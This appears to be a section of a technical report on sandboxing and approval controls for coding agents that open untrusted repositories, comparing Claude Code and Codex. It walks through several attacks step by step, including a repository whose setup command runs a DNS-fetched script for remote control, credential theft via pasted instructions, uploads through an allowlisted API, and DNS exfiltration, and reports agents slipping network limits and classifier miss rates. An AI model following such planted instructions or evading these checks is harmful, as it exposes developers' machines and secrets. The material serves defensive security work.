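Suppose a developer asks an agent to build an open-source project and fix a failing test. The build instructions are in the README, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to read it because strangers wrote it.

A conventional project can avoid this problem. The quarantined model can choose the build system from a list of eight that the company supports, which gives an attacker at most three bits of influence, and the program can run a fixed command for each. The program can then have the quarantined model read the source code and error messages, write a patch, and try again up to five times, and finally open a draft pull request. A hostile comment in the code might produce a bad patch, but it could not add a step that publishes a release. The patch would still need review, as it would under GitHub's design, which separates proposing a change from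 applying it.

The design works less well when the README says to install a particular database, change two settings and run a script first. The program would have to take those commands from the file and pass them to a shell. If the policy blocks untrusted commands, the build stops, much as FIDES blocks payment of a bill found in a file. If the policy allows them, whoever wrote the README can run commands in the agent's shell, and the fixed plan gives little protection. The developer could approve each command, but a difficult build may need dozens, each with its own error message, and few people would read them all carefully.

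Trusting content based on its author is a better defense when the company knows who the author is. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems, so the Rule of Two requires it to avoid untrusted input. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review material that the filter has wrongly excluded. This suits a company's own repositories, but it would prevent an agent on a public project from reading bug reports from strangers. It also can't help with a repository the developer has just downloaded.

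Progent's results don't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues tested it with OpenHands, a coding agent, but on AgentDojo's tasks involving emails and bank payments. The way they connected it also doesn't cover an agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent may well include the shell.

Even if CaMeL's plan is perfect, running the project's tests can be unsafe. The interpreter handles the test run as a single permitted call, but the tests are code written by a stranger and can do anything the machine allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the reverse problem, in which a sandbox that permits email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one that carries stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. An agent that builds unfamiliar code therefore needs limits on the machine as well as on its plan.

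## Sandboxes for coding agents that open unfamiliar repositories

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products, showed how an attacker could take over a developer's computer through an ordinary-looking repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe what happened after a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running:

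1. The agent read the setup notes and installed the Python package they required.
2. It tried to use the package, which stopped with an error that named the command for initialising it.
3. The agent ran that command, as most developers would.
4. The command started a setup script, which looked up a text record in DNS and ran whatever text came back. DNS is the system that turns website names into network addresses, and the owner of a domain can store short texts there too.

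The attacker controlled the record. Its text opened a connection to the attacker's server, which let the attacker run commands with all the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two lines reporting a normal setup.

Reading every file in the repository would not have revealed the harmful code, because it was in the DNS record. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, would have missed it for the same reason. The attacker could also keep the record harmless until reviewers had finished and then change it without touching the repository.

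The repository contains a script that runs text from the internet, and a scanner could have a rule against that, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they claim that no scanner would ever catch this attack. But legitimate installers often download and run code too, so the rule would raise many false alarms. It also could not show what the text would do. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how often the attack worked or which approval settings the developer used.

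### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox for a coding agent can limit what commands do to files. The operating system applies these limits to each command and every program it starts. This matters in the 0DIN case, where the agent ran a harmless-looking command and the damage came from a script that the command started.

A network allowlist lists the sites that commands may contact. In a strict version, commands have no direct network connection and must send their traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to the listed sites.

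Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real token, and its proxy inserts the token into requests to approved sites, so an attacker who copies the placeholder gets nothing useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why this protection should not depend on the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little basis for treating it as suspicious.

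Finally, the developer can delete the whole environment after each task, which removes any login key or scheduled job that an attacker planted there. This does not recover stolen data, and the developer must either set up the tools again for the next task or start from a saved clean copy.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the file and network limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025. The table compares Claude Code's current defaults with those that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists for Codex on a developer's own machine.

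| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | Closed, but the user can approve one site at a time | Closed, but the user can approve a command or turn on access |
| The agent's own settings in the project | Protected from changes | Protected from changes |

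The protected settings address the kind of flaw that let GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval questions.

Claude Code opens network access by adding sites to a list of allowed sites. In Codex, turning on network access lets commands contact any site unless the user also turns on a separate allowlist feature.

Neither product's default settings can be relied on to protect stored passwords. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. The defaults that OpenAI lists for local use restrict writing and network access. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's file-reading tool and connections to outside tools have separate rules, so blocking shell commands from reading a password file does not stop the agent from reading it in other ways. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally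 runs commands without it, though a company can change that setting.

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's servers. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the developer has supplied. OpenAI's software then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This works well if setup installs only trusted components. However, if a developer copied the 0DIN project's initialisation step into the setup phase, the attacker's code would run while the secrets were still there and could steal them, although the developer's own computer would be safe.

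### The 0DIN attack in four settings

Suppose the developer uses limits like Claude Code's, keeps some secrets where commands can read them, and approves no exceptions. The table shows what the attacker would get from the original attack and from a version with the harmful code in the repository itself. These outcomes are inferences from Anthropic's description of Claude Code's limits, not test results.

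| Setting | Original attack | Harmful code in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Control of the developer's account, with its files and secrets | The same |
| File limits only | Remote control inside the sandbox, with access to most files and secrets but the power to change only the project and temporary files | The same |
| Network limits only | Nothing, because the DNS lookup fails | No connection at first, but the power to change files that later run outside the sandbox |
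| Both | Nothing, because the DNS lookup fails | The power to change the project, with no direct way to send data out |

File limits alone are a poor defence against theft, because an attacker can copy a cloud credential and use it from another computer, where the sandbox has no effect. Blocking access to the developer's personal folders would help, but some secrets are in environment variables (settings that commands inherit when they start), and the developer has to remove those separately.

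Network limits alone stop the published attack completely, but a sandbox also needs file limits. Without them, code that arrives with the repository could rewrite a file that the developer's terminal runs whenever it opens. The next time the developer opened a terminal, the rewritten file would run outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic gives a similar warning about turning off its file limits.

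Even with both limits, the attack could still succeed later, outside the sandbox. The setup script in the demonstration continued when the lookup returned nothing, so it would have reported success inside the sandbox. The developer might then run the same setup in an ordinary terminal, which the sandbox does not cover, and the attacker would get everything in the first row.

A different script might stop with a network error instead. Claude Code may then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, and a user who approves without checking would give the attacker the same access. Users can disable these retries, but some legitimate tools need them. Docker, which many projects use to run their software in containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients. A company that disables retries must exempt such tools in advance, and they then run with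 the developer's full access.

### Asking before each command

The simplest alternative to a sandbox is to have the agent ask before it runs anything. In the 0DIN case, the user would have seen a routine initialisation command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a nearly identical example of an approval request with no useful information. Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports evidently involved both).

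Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including scripts and anything those scripts download. That would have exposed this attack to a developer who read it all. The agent would also have to run the exact copy it had shown, because the attacker could change the DNS record between the approval and the run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only the command.

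People also stop reading approval requests when they get many of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, though careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic's experiment provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

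The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support switching its users to automatic approval. But even if people were several times more careful at work, they would still approve many dangerous commands.

An independent study found better human judgement than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance. The results imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, compared with roughly 54% for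 automated review and 40% for the group that wrote rules. There were far fewer questions than in a long coding session, and the actions were easier to understand than shell commands, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result.

The people with rules did worst because they rarely decided anything in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133.

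Letting software learn from past approvals would not necessarily help. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that practitioners' decisions depended on the task, the risk and the time available. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

Too many permission requests can also lead people to remove the protection altogether. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. Such a rule would have automatically approved the 0DIN project's initialisation command. Sandboxes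 help because most commands can run inside them without approval. Anthropic says its sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

### Letting a classifier approve

Both companies now offer a second model that approves or refuses actions in the user's place. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first check flags doubtful actions and a slower one examines them. The classifier that runs these checks reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps an attacker's text away from the classifier, but the classifier would probably also have seen the 0DIN command without the script behind it. One of Anthropic's default rules is against running code from untrusted repositories, but the developer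 had asked the agent to get this project running, which could easily count as permission.

OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job because Codex already runs in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer examines only requests for actions that the sandbox would block or that otherwise need approval. It can see what the agent has read and can check files itself, though it rarely checks them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

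The developers have published these error rates:

| Classifier and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Codex, synthetic actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Missed 9.7% |
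| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The second row is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Codex's best result covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Codex missed 9.8% of cases when the test also included destructive deletions and altered data, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those cases too minor to block.

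Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a safety research company, to attack its classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes some attacks Anthropic had seen while making its changes. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement was not just memorisation.

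In a third test, Trajectory Labs, another company Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attempts on average had succeeded against the same models with no permission checks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its reviewer on.

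In July 2026 the AI Now Institute reported that instructions scattered through a library's source code could defeat the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex.

A classifier is probably a better judge than a person tired from answering dozens of questions a day. But as with any filter, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get past it. Both products limit this by stopping the agent or calling the user after three refusals in a row. Codex's combination of sandbox and classifier seems better for unfamiliar repositories. The sandbox contains ordinary commands regardless of what the classifier decides, so a wrong decision matters only for the few commands that need to run outside it.

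### Data that leaves through permitted routes

An allowlist has to include the sites an agent needs, and an attacker may be able to use those sites too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. Outside researchers put a file containing hidden instructions and their own Anthropic access key in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the researchers' Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on the allowlist.

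Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only requests that carry the session's own token. That fix is harder to apply to GitHub, where a coding agent may have good reasons to contact many people's repositories. Anthropic also warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to disguise its destination, since the proxy normally relies on the site name the code gives and does not inspect encrypted traffic.

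Malicious code can also leak stolen data by putting it in the domain names it looks up, because whoever runs a domain's DNS server can see lookups under that domain. Blocking web connections does not prevent this if the sandbox still lets commands make DNS lookups. Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct lookups, so it would have stopped the 0DIN script. OpenAI warns that Codex's checks reduce but do not eliminate the risk of a related attack, in which a name passes the check and then resolves to a private address. It advises users who face hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level of the network.

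OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally with a list of approved sites, blocks a popular text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. This is less convenient than open access but much safer, and the list can grow as developers learn what their projects need.

### Flaws in the sandbox

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a repository run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, the agent read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could make it run a program. Claude Code now loads them only after the user agrees. PentesterLab (2026) describes another flaw that let a malicious repository run code outside Claude Code's sandbox. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing also got past restrictions on their network access.

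Anthropic says the standard isolation software in its products held up, while components it built itself failed. Developers who build their own sandbox should therefore use established components where they can. To open an unfamiliar repository, they can also run the whole agent in a disposable virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials. An attacker who escaped Claude Code's own sandbox would then still have to escape the virtual machine.

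Stronger isolation can make attacks harder to notice. Companies that tested Cowork found their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect records afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

### Harmful code in a merged change

Even if a sandbox contains every command, malicious code can leave it in the agent's finished work. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The test runs the repository's own code, and the sandbox lets that code write to the project, so it could add a few lines to the files the agent is changing. If the developer merges the result, those lines will run outside the sandbox, on build servers and users' computers.

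Anthropic's classifier does not check edits inside the project either, because people can review them later through version control. Protection then depends on that review, and both busy maintainers and AI reviewers can miss attacks. A project can make review easier by copying out of the sandbox only the files the task was meant to change, and by holding any changes to build scripts or workflows for a separate review. In the example, the developer would have a short patch to read, although a backdoor in the function that needed fixing could still get through.
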